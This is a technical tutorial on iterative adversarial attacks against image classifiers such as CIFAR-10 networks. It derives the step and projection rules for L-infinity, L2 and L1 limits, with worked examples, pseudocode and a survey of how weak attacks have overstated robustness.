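# Update steps and projections in iterative adversarial attacks under L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits

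## The attack loop, the norm limit and the image range

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer on it. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018) describe a typical case, a photograph of a pig that looks untouched to a person but that a neural network labels an airliner. Researchers make such images to measure how far they can trust a classifier and to train more resistant ones. The usual method is iterative. The attacker computes how the classifier's error responds to each part of the image, changes the image a little in the direction that increases the error, pulls the result back within set limits, and repeats. The step and the way of pulling the image back both depend on the form of those limits, such as whether they cap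 the change to each pixel or the total change across the image.

### The attacker's problem

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, called coordinates. Each coordinate is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that is commonly used in this research, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each image has d = 3,072 coordinates. Image files store the same values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so limits often appear as fractions with denominator 255, and one grey level is 1/255.

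The classifier returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the parameters of the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. As Belyaeva and colleagues explain, an attack turns this around: the parameters stay fixed, the image varies, and the aim is to raise the loss. In symbols, the attacker wants to

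    maximize L(x + δ)   subject to   ‖δ‖ ≤ ε   and   x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

Here x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the attacked image minus the original, with one entry per coordinate. L is the fixed classifier's loss for the correct label. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a vector. The radius ε, also called the budget, is the largest norm the perturbation may have. The last condition keeps every coordinate of the attacked image between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image.

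The attack follows the slope of a loss because the loss changes smoothly, whereas the attacker's actual goal, a wrong label, is either met or not and gives no slope to follow. A higher loss is only a substitute for that goal, and attacks that rely on it can fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network with scores so extreme that the slope of the cross-entropy rounded to zero in almost every coordinate. Their attack on that loss lowered the accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. A version of the attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%.

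### Step and projection

The loop has two lines:

    step:         u = zₜ + η · s(g)
    projection:   zₜ₊₁ = P(u)

The attacked image after t rounds is zₜ. The gradient g is the vector of slopes of the loss at zₜ, one per coordinate. A large positive entry means that brightening that coordinate raises the loss quickly. The function s turns the gradient into a direction of fixed size, and the step size η sets how far to move. The intermediate point u may violate the limits, so the projection P replaces it with the nearest image that satisfies them, measured by straight-line distance whatever norm defines the limit. The starting point z₀ is either the original image or a random allowed image close to it. Each round requires one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient.

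Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this scheme the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. They ran it under the L-infinity limit, where s takes the sign of each gradient entry. A single step with η equal to the full radius gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

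Only s and P in the loop depend on the norm, so it is easy to change too little when adapting an implementation from one norm to another.

Because the loop needs gradients, it assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or attack a substitute network and hope that the images also fool the target. Transferred attacks can be much weaker. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps directly on a CIFAR-10 network, it still classified 50.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the images.

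### Four measures of size

Take a perturbation of three coordinates, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

- The L-infinity norm is the largest magnitude of any entry, here 0.4.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes, here 0.7.
- The L0 measure is the number of entries that are not zero, here 2. Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation doubles its size under the other three and leaves this count unchanged.

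The norm ball is the set of all images whose perturbation has norm at most ε. With two coordinates, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three coordinates, they become a cube, a solid sphere and an octahedron, which is called a cross-polytope in the general case. At a corner of the cube every coordinate has changed by ε, while at a corner of the cross-polytope only one coordinate has changed, also by ε. For a CIFAR-10 image the cross-polytope has 6,144 corners, two per coordinate.

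Unlike the other limits, an L0 limit restricts only how many coordinates may change. If one coordinate out of three may change, the allowed points form three lines through the original point, parallel to the axes. If two may change, they form three planes through that point. These lines and planes are infinite, so only the range of valid image values bounds the size of the change.

For any perturbation, the L-infinity norm is at most the L2 norm, which is at most the L1 norm. The L2 norm can be up to √d times the L-infinity norm, and the L1 norm can be up to √d times the L2 norm. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.4. The same radius therefore allows much larger perturbations under L-infinity than under L2, and under L2 than under L1.

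### The image box and the usual radii

Images with all coordinates between 0 and 1 form the box [0,1]^d. The attacker may use only points in the feasible set, which is the intersection of the norm ball with this box. When the L-infinity radius is small, the box adds little restriction because it affects only coordinates near 0 or 1. A coordinate at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, but one in the middle of the range can move by the full radius in either direction.

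Under an L1 limit, the image box changes the shape of the set of allowed images by cutting the corners off the L1 ball. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) illustrates this in three dimensions with an octahedron of radius 1 around a point inside the unit cube, where the cube cuts off all the octahedron's tips. For CIFAR-10, the paper uses an L1 radius of 12. Reaching a corner of that ball would require changing one coordinate by 12, but no coordinate can change by more than 1, so all 6,144 corners lie outside the image box. This is why projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping to the box does not, in general, give the nearest allowed image.

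The table compares the L1 radius of 12 with common L-infinity and L2 radii. The figures are calculated for d = 3,072, and those in the last three columns hold if the attacker spreads the budget evenly and the box constraint does not limit the perturbation.

| Limit on CIFAR-10 | Largest possible change to one coordinate | Even change per coordinate | L2 norm if even | L1 norm if even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
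| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 (8 grey levels) | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0090 (2.3 grey levels) | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 0.0039 (1 grey level) | 0.22 | 12 |

An L1 limit of 12 allows an attacker to turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three channels and each channel moves by 1. Changing every coordinate in the image by one grey level would slightly exceed the limit, with an L1 norm of 12.05. The attacker must change at least 12 coordinates to reach the limit, and 12 are enough only if they all start at exactly 0 or 1. On a uniformly mid-grey image, where each coordinate can move by only 0.5 in either direction, the minimum is 24.

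None of the three feasible sets contains another. A perturbation that changes twelve coordinates by 1 each has an L2 norm of 3.46, about seven times the usual L2 radius, while a full-strength L-infinity perturbation has an L1 norm eight times the L1 limit. Resistance to one kind of perturbation need not carry over to the others.

These radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, fixes 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. Both values come from earlier researchers, who chose them so that perturbations within the limit should preserve an image's true content. Mądry and colleagues point out that an L-infinity attacker with a radius above 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust at that radius. Much smaller radii are also disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark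 for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognize the attacked images almost every time. This objection matters for what the benchmark implies for practice, but much less for comparing attacks at the same radius.

Papers agree less on L1 limits. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 186 robust models from the four available RobustBench tracks, none of which uses L1. Radii also differ between papers. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses 4 as its main L1 budget on CIFAR-10. Units add to the confusion, because an L1 radius of 12 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 3,060 on the scale from 0 to 255. One paper compared in *Mind the Box* gave its radius as 2000/255, or about 7.8, and Croce and Hein learned only by writing to its authors that the published accuracy was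 for a radius of 12. Shirian and colleagues state all limits in the raw range from 0 to 1. An implementation that does the same should put any rescaling of the input inside the classifier, so that the limits apply to the original image scale.

### Robust accuracy and weak attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues strictly define it, is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the feasible set. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. For norm balls the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images. Certification methods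 prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images whose predicted label the attack changes within the limits. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right and the attack flips 57 of those, the success rate is 60% and the robust accuracy is 38%.

An early RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at both the L-infinity and the L2 radius. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

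A network's measured accuracy under attack can change a lot with the attacker's effort alone. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single step of FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their own network. Croce and Hein later attacked it with AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks with one black-box attack and adjusts its own step sizes, and measured 44.04% accuracy.

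For many other defences, the published robust accuracy was far too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and got a lower figure than the papers reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8; one network went from 66.9% to 26.93%. The original evaluations had mostly used PGD or something weaker. PGD itself was sound, but people had set it up badly. Croce and Hein blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in particular.

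L1 evaluations have the same weakness. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein attacked twelve CIFAR-10 models at an L1 radius of 12, using 1,000 test images for each. Two models with reported L1 accuracies of 54.0% and 53.0% scored 46.8% and 46.5%, and one with a reported 59.63% scored 7.6%. The tests also show that L-infinity accuracy is a poor guide to L1 accuracy. A network that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 has 59.53% robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but 8.3% at an L1 radius of 12.

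## Deriving the update step from the norm

For each norm, the best step direction for a given gradient g is the exact solution of a small optimization problem. Close to the current image the loss is nearly linear, so a small move v changes it by about the inner product g·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker looks for the move that makes this sum as large as possible:

    maximize   g·v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d v_d   subject to   ‖v‖ ≤ 1

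Multiplying the solution by the step size η gives the steepest-ascent step. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) call the loop built on this step projected steepest descent. They observe that attackers usually measure the step in the same norm that limits the perturbation. The loop doesn't require the two norms to match, but matching them is the natural default. When they match, a single step of size ε from the original image stays inside the norm ball and solves the linearized attack problem.

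The largest possible value of g·v is the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖*. A step of size η along the maximizing v therefore raises the linear approximation of the loss by η‖g‖*.

### The best step under each norm

The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' magnitudes, each raised to the power p. It gives the L1 norm at p = 1, the L2 norm at p = 2 and the L-infinity norm in the limit of large p. Hölder's inequality bounds the inner product of two vectors by a product of such norms:

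    g·v ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖v‖_p   where   1/p + 1/q = 1

The condition 1/p + 1/q = 1 pairs p = ∞ with q = 1, p = 2 with q = 2, and p = 1 with q = ∞. If v has p-norm at most 1, the gain g·v cannot exceed ‖g‖_q, so any v of p-norm 1 that reaches this bound is a best step.

Under the L-infinity limit, no entry of v is larger than 1 in magnitude, so each product gᵢvᵢ is at most |gᵢ|, and their sum is at most ‖g‖₁. Setting v = sign(g) makes every product equal to |gᵢ|, so the sum reaches this bound. Where gᵢ is zero, any vᵢ between −1 and 1 gives the same sum, and implementations normally use 0.

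The inner product of g and v is the product of their L2 lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine equals 1 only if v points along g, so the best step under a unit L2 limit is g/‖g‖₂, with gain ‖g‖₂.

Under the L1 limit, let m be the largest magnitude in g. The gain is at most the sum of the |gᵢ||vᵢ|, which is at most m because no |gᵢ| exceeds m and the |vᵢ| sum to at most 1. The step reaches this bound by putting the whole unit on the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude, with the same sign as that entry. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) explains that the limit caps the total change, so all of it goes where it produces the most gain. If several entries tie for the largest magnitude, dividing the unit among them in any proportion, with matching signs, gives the same gain.

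The L1 rule should pick the gradient entry with the largest absolute value, but the formula printed in that 2015 paper omits the absolute value and picks the largest signed entry. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) also omits it, while Maini and colleagues print the rule correctly. On a gradient of (−0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), code that takes the largest signed entry would move the second coordinate and get half the available gain.

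The three gains show that L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other and that L2 is dual to itself. They also make the dual norm of the gradient a rough measure of how vulnerable a classifier is. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the loss increase under a small attack of radius ε the same way, as ε‖g‖*. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports that an undefended CIFAR-10 network had gradients with L2 norms of up to 85.2 on the test images, and that an attack of L2 size 0.1 raised its error to 54%. After training that combined several defences, including a penalty on the gradient norm, the largest norm was 9.2 and the error under the same attack was 12%. However, a small gradient does not prove robustness, because a network can have tiny gradients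 at the original images and still be easy to fool further away.

### From one coordinate to all signs

A single formula covers every p between 1 and infinity:

    vᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

Two calculations confirm it. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the product p(q − 1) equals q, so Σ|vᵢ|^p = Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖_q^q = 1 and v has p-norm 1. The inner product g·v is Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ‖g‖_q, which is the bound in Hölder's inequality. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) uses this vector in its analysis of general norms, and Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use it as an attack for p ≥ 2. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that v is also the gradient of the q-norm at g, so an implementer can check a hand-written step against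 the automatic derivative of that norm.

The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1) and determines how strongly the step favours the coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes. The table has an example for g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

| p | Exponent q − 1 | Best step of p-norm 1 | Gain ‖g‖_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.600 |
| 1.5 | 2 | (0.902, −0.226, 0.100, 0.025) | 0.632 |
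| 2 | 1 | (0.849, −0.424, 0.283, 0.141) | 0.707 |
| 4 | 1/3 | (0.873, −0.693, 0.605, 0.481) | 0.901 |
| 10 | 1/9 | (0.938, −0.869, 0.830, 0.769) | 1.066 |
| infinity | 0 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1.200 |

The gains per unit radius are 1.2 under L-infinity, 0.707 under L2 and 0.6 under L1. They rise with p because the ball of radius 1 grows with p. The radii used in practice differ widely between norms, so these gains do not show that L-infinity attacks are more dangerous at those radii.

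At p = 1 the exponent is infinite, so the formula has to be read as a limit. As the exponent grows, the power of each ratio of |gᵢ| to the largest magnitude goes to zero unless the ratio is exactly 1, so only the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude stays non-zero. If several coordinates tie for the largest, the limit divides the unit norm equally among them. At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, which turns every non-zero magnitude into 1 and leaves only the signs.

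Large finite values of p behave much like infinity. A coordinate whose slope is a thousandth of the steepest one moves a thousandth as far at p = 2, a tenth as far at p = 4, and 80% as far at p = 32. But for any p strictly between 1 and infinity, the step changes continuously when one gradient entry passes through zero or overtakes another. The sign step flips a coordinate from −1 to 1 when its slope changes sign, however small the slope, and the L1 step jumps to a different coordinate as soon as another entry becomes the largest in magnitude.

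Mehouachi and Jabari studied intermediate values of p because a network trained on one-step L-infinity attacks can suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting one-step attacks. This is called catastrophic overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 runs at radius 8/255, networks trained with p of 32 or more were more robust at first but then became prone to this failure. Lower values of p avoided it but gave less robustness.

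### The cost of a mismatched step

A common way to adapt an attack to a new norm is to rescale the old step to the new size. The rescaled step stays within the limit but gains less than the best step for the new norm. With the same four-entry gradient, the sign step (1, −1, 1, 1) has an L2 norm of 2. Halving it to fit the L2 ball gives a gain of 0.6, or 85% of the best L2 gain. Dividing the gradient by 0.6 fits it into the L-infinity ball as (1, −0.5, 0.33, 0.17). This gives a gain of 0.833, or 69% of the best L-infinity gain, because three of the four coordinates move less than the limit allows.

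| Step, rescaled to norm 1 | Gain in the L-infinity ball | Gain in the L2 ball | Gain in the L1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 1.2 (100%) | 0.6 (85%) | 0.3 (50%) |
| Gradient | 0.833 (69%) | 0.707 (100%) | 0.417 (69%) |
| Steepest coordinate only | 0.6 (50%) | 0.6 (85%) | 0.6 (100%) |

The share of the L2 gain that a sign step keeps is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. If no entry of g is zero, this is

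    cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

In the example, the cosine is 1.2/(2 × 0.707) = 0.85. It equals 1 when all entries have the same magnitude, and it approaches 1/√d when one entry is much larger than the rest, as *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) notes. For a CIFAR-10 image, that lower limit is 0.018.

If the entries behave like independent draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, their average magnitude is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The L1 norm is then close to 0.80·d standard deviations and the L2 norm close to √d standard deviations, so the cosine is about 0.80 regardless of image size. Mehouachi and Jabari express the same quantity as an effective number of active coordinates, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which equals d·cos²θ. This number is 2.88 out of 4 for the example, and about 1,960 out of 3,072 for a Gaussian gradient on CIFAR-10.

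Real gradients can be more concentrated. Finlay and colleagues list the largest L1 and L2 gradient norms they found on test images for each network. Dividing the largest L1 norm by the largest L2 norm and by √d gives an upper bound on the cosine for the image with the largest L2 norm. The bound is 0.66 for their undefended 34-layer residual network and 0.64 for a nine-layer convolutional one. On those images, a sign step in an L2 attack loses more than a third of the linear gain.

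Other mismatches become much worse as the number of coordinates grows. Among 3,072 Gaussian entries, the largest magnitude is typically about 3.7 standard deviations. A gradient step rescaled to the L-infinity ball achieves about a third of the best gain, because the largest entry sets the scale for all the others. A sign step rescaled to an L1 ball achieves about a fifth, and moving only the steepest coordinate in an L2 attack achieves about 7%.

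For a single step on a linear loss, the gain depends on the step's length as well as its angle to the gradient, and an L-infinity limit allows the sign step to be longer than the rescaled gradient. In the four-entry example, the sign step has length 2 and a cosine of 0.85, and the rescaled gradient has length 1.18 and a cosine of 1, so the sign step gains 44% more. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* treats the angle as a defect of L-infinity attacks too, but that objection fails in this case. The angle may matter over several steps on a curved loss, where going far in a direction that is only roughly right can carry the image past the point of highest loss.

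Experiments support matching the attack to the norm. Finlay and colleagues ran seven attacks on three network architectures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without defences, and measured the perturbations in both L-infinity and L2. For every model and defence, iterated sign steps were the strongest attack by L-infinity distance, and projected gradient steps under L2 were the strongest by L2 distance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the step, because the two attacks also project differently, and nearly all settings were the defaults of one software library. It also did not include L1, where the one-coordinate step performs poorly in practice even though it gives the largest increase in the linear approximation of the loss for a given step size.

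### Normalized and scaled steps

Optimization papers often use the name "steepest descent" for a slightly different rule. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, study the training of networks, where no limit fixes the length of a step. They penalize long steps instead. With the signs reversed for an attack, their problem is

    maximize   g·v − (M/2)‖v‖²

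The constant M bounds how fast the gradient can change, with distances measured in the chosen norm and gradient changes in its dual. We can solve the problem by writing v as a length r times a vector of norm 1. For any r, the best vector of norm 1 is the steepest-ascent direction, which leaves r‖g‖* − Mr²/2 to maximize. The maximum is at r = ‖g‖*/M, so the solution points in the steepest-ascent direction and its length is proportional to the dual norm of the gradient. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, state this split into direction and length for any norm, and point out that one can take the direction from the formula and set the length another way.

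An attack with normalized steps does that. With M = 1 and the four-entry gradient g, the scaled steps would be (1.2, −1.2, 1.2, 1.2) under L-infinity, g under L2, and (0.6, 0, 0, 0) under L1. Dividing the gradient by a thousand would make all three scaled steps a thousand times shorter but leave the normalized steps unchanged.

Maini and colleagues explain that attackers normalize because gradients at the original images are usually too small for efficient progress. Cross-entropy makes this worse on images that the network classifies confidently. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is the predicted probability of that class minus 1, so it is −0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and −0.0001 at 0.9999. If the scores respond to the image equally strongly in both cases, a step proportional to the gradient is about 5,000 times shorter on the confident image. Normalization also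 lets attackers set the step size relative to the radius. Maini and colleagues used L-infinity steps of 0.003 within a radius of 0.03, so a coordinate whose slope keeps its sign reaches the limit in ten steps, however steep the loss is.

The drawback is that a normalized step does not shrink as the attack approaches a maximum. Balles and colleagues prove that a scaled step improves the loss by at least ‖g‖*²/(2M). By the same reasoning, a normalized step is guaranteed to improve the loss only if η is below 2‖g‖*/M. Near a maximum, where the gradient is small, a fixed η can exceed this limit and the step can overshoot. Many networks contain units that make the gradient jump at certain inputs, so no finite M exists and these guarantees are only a guide.

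Normalization also cannot recover gradient information lost to rounding. In the network with extreme scores that Croce and Hein examined, most gradient entries had rounded to zero, and the sign of zero is zero. If the whole gradient is zero, the L2 formula divides zero by zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which prevents an error but still leaves the attack without a direction.

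### Limits of the linear argument

The argument is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. The score is w·x + b, and the loss depends on the image only through the margin, which is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. A perturbation of norm ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖*, and the steepest-ascent step achieves this reduction. The loss always rises as the margin falls, even if it is a curved function of the margin, so the same perturbation maximizes the loss.

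A deep network's loss curves as the input changes. Finlay and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth enough, a sign step of size ε under L-infinity, or a normalized gradient step of size ε under L2, raises the loss to within an error of order ε² of the maximum possible for a perturbation of that size. For small radii, halving ε reduces the gain in loss to about half and the error to about a quarter. They do not show how small ε must be for a particular network.

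Mehouachi and Jabari describe what the linear step misses. If the highest loss in an L2 ball lies on its boundary, the best perturbation δ satisfies

    δ = ε · ∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. This condition involves the slope at the end of the step, whereas the one-step formula uses the slope at the start. The two agree if the gradient keeps its direction along the way. Repeatedly inserting the latest δ on the right-hand side is one way to look for a solution. It converges, according to their analysis, when 2ε times the size of the matrix of second derivatives is smaller than the gradient norm at the original image.

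As an empirical check, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) computes the average cosine between one-step perturbations from FGSM and multi-step perturbations from PGD. A low value suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the loss is high within the radius, and that one-step attacks may fail on a network that is not robust. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* gives a related reason to iterate. Under L2, multi-step perturbations line up closely with the direction that changes the network's scores most, and a single gradient generally doesn't approximate that direction well enough.

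Even on a perfectly linear loss, the step that raises the loss most on its own may not raise it most once the result is projected. Take two coordinates, an L2 radius of 1 and a step size of 0.5. Let the current perturbation be (1, 0), on the boundary, and let the gradient be (0, 1). The steepest-ascent step leads to (1, 0.5), which has length 1.118. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.447), which reduces the increase in loss from 0.5 to 0.447. The step (−0.125, 0.484) also has length 0.5, but it leads to (0.875, 0.484), which is on the boundary and needs no projection. It raises the loss by 0.484, about 8% more than the steepest-ascent step does after projection.

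Projection can also correct a step that doesn't match the norm. Multiplying the four-entry gradient by 10 and clipping the result, (6, −3, 2, 1), to the range from −1 to 1 gives (1, −1, 1, 1), which is the sign step. The earlier 69% figure applies to a gradient that the attacker shrinks to fit the L-infinity ball, not to one that overshoots the ball and is then clipped. On related grounds, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) questions whether multi-step L-infinity attacks need the sign. It cites earlier experiments in which signed gradients clearly beat raw ones in a single step, but notes that taking signs discards the magnitudes, which may carry useful information from one step to the next.

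## Running the attack under L-infinity and L2 limits

Under an L-infinity or L2 limit, the attack takes only a few lines of code. The step, the projection and the random start all depend on the norm. The attack class in THU-ML's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, part of a robustness library from Tsinghua University, requires the programmer to supply all three for each norm. If one of them is wrong, the code usually still runs and returns an accuracy, so the error is easy to miss.

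### Signs and clipping under L-infinity

    lo = max(x − ε, 0)
    hi = min(x + ε, 1)
    z  = clip(x + s, lo, hi)        s uniform in [−ε, ε] per coordinate, or zero
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of the loss at z
        z = z + η · sign(g)
        z = clip(z, lo, hi)

Every operation here acts on each coordinate separately. Clipping, which replaces values below lo with lo and values above hi with hi, is the exact projection. The squared distance from a point u to a candidate v is the sum of the terms (uᵢ − vᵢ)². Each vᵢ can vary independently between its own bounds, so the sum is smallest when every term is smallest. Clipping minimizes each term because it keeps uᵢ if it lies between the bounds and otherwise moves it to the closer bound. The image box also limits each coordinate separately, so one clip can enforce both limits.

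Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for PyTorch, clips twice instead, first the perturbation to [−ε, ε] and then the image to [0,1]. The result is the same because both intervals contain the original value. Its defaults are a radius of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps.

As an example, take an image of three coordinates, x = (0.50, 0.98, 0.20), with ε = 0.03 and η = 0.02. Let the loss rise by 3δ₁ + δ₂ + 0.4δ₃ − 20δ₃² above its value at x, so that the gradient is (3, 1, 0.4 − 40δ₃). The bounds are 0.47 to 0.53 for the first coordinate, 0.95 to 1 for the second and 0.17 to 0.23 for the third. Starting from x, the loop gives:

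| Round | Gradient | Image after the sign step | Image after clipping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0.4) | (0.52, 1.00, 0.22) | (0.52, 1.00, 0.22) | 0.080 |
| 2 | (3, 1, −0.4) | (0.54, 1.02, 0.20) | (0.53, 1.00, 0.20) | 0.110 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0.4) | (0.55, 1.02, 0.22) | (0.53, 1.00, 0.22) | 0.110 |

The radius limits the first coordinate, and the image box limits the second. In the third coordinate, the loss peaks at δ₃ = 0.01, but the fixed step jumps over the peak, so the coordinate alternates between 0 and 0.02 and adds nothing to the loss. Halving the step size in the third round would land exactly on the peak. The loss can rise by at most 0.112.

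### Normalizing and rescaling under L2

    z = clip(x + r · n/‖n‖₂, 0, 1)        n Gaussian, r a random length up to ε; or z = x
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of the loss at z
        δ = z − x + η · g / max(‖g‖₂, c)
        δ = δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)
        z = clip(x + δ, 0, 1)

The small constant c, for example 10⁻¹², prevents a division by zero. The next line leaves a perturbation of length at most ε unchanged and shrinks a longer one to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection onto the L2 ball. By the triangle inequality, the distance from δ to any perturbation v in the ball is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ‖v‖₂, which is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε. The rescaled vector εδ/‖δ‖₂ is at that distance from δ, so nothing in the ball is closer. The final clip can only shorten the perturbation, so the image stays within both limits, though it isn't always the nearest such image.

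With the same image, loss, radius and step size, the L2 loop gives:

| Round | Gradient | Perturbation after the step | Its length | Perturbation after rescaling | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0.400) | (0.0188, 0.0063, 0.0025) | 0.020 | unchanged | 0.0636 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 0.300) | (0.0377, 0.0126, 0.0044) | 0.040 | (0.0283, 0.0094, 0.0033) | 0.0954 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0.268) | (0.0472, 0.0157, 0.0050) | 0.050 | (0.0283, 0.0094, 0.0030) | 0.0954 |

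The third coordinate now moves in proportion to its slope and settles near 0.0027 instead of jumping back and forth. Clipping to the image box changes nothing, because the second coordinate rises only to 0.989.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) ran both loops on networks that predict the brain's response to an image. They clipped the image to its valid range only once, after the last step. The attack may therefore compute gradients at points that are not valid images, and the final clip can undo part of the gain. Clipping in every round, as Torchattacks does, avoids both problems.

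The number of steps T times the step size η is the farthest the attack can move the perturbation. A random start can put a coordinate at one end of its range when the best value is at the other end, 2ε away, so T·η should be at least 2ε. The Torchattacks defaults for L-infinity allow a total movement of 20/255, where 2ε is 16/255. Its L2 defaults, ten steps of 0.2 for a radius of 1, allow exactly 2ε. McNeal and Ratan Murty take five equal steps for an L2 radius of 5, so their perturbation reaches the limit only if the gradient keeps its direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use 50 steps of ε/4 under both norms, which allows 12.5ε, and run the attack five times for each image.

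### What the sign discards

The sign of a gradient entry gives the direction in which to move a coordinate but not how much the move matters. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the example of a gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸), whose sign vector is (1, 1), 45 degrees away from the gradient. The paper instead rescales the entries on a logarithmic scale, which gives (1.46, 0.54), about 20 degrees away.

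The sign step is the best L-infinity step on a linear loss, so discarding the magnitudes doesn't weaken it. But a loss can fall again after a small rise, as it does along the third coordinate in the example, and then a full-size step is too large.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, object that taking the gradient's sign allows very few directions. With two coordinates, there are four diagonal directions, plus four along the axes that are possible only when one gradient entry is exactly zero. In their two-dimensional example, an attack with sign steps zigzags to a mediocre point, while an attack along the gradient reaches the best one. They propose multiplying the gradient by a scaling factor and clipping the result.

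The number of possible sign vectors is less informative for real images, because with 3,072 coordinates there are 2^3072 of them even without any zeros. The angle between the sign vector and the gradient matters more, and it is about 37 degrees for a gradient with Gaussian entries. Repeated steps also combine into directions that no single step could take, but the step size limits the precision of the result. Starting from the original image with ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a coordinate away from the edges of the image box can take only nine values.

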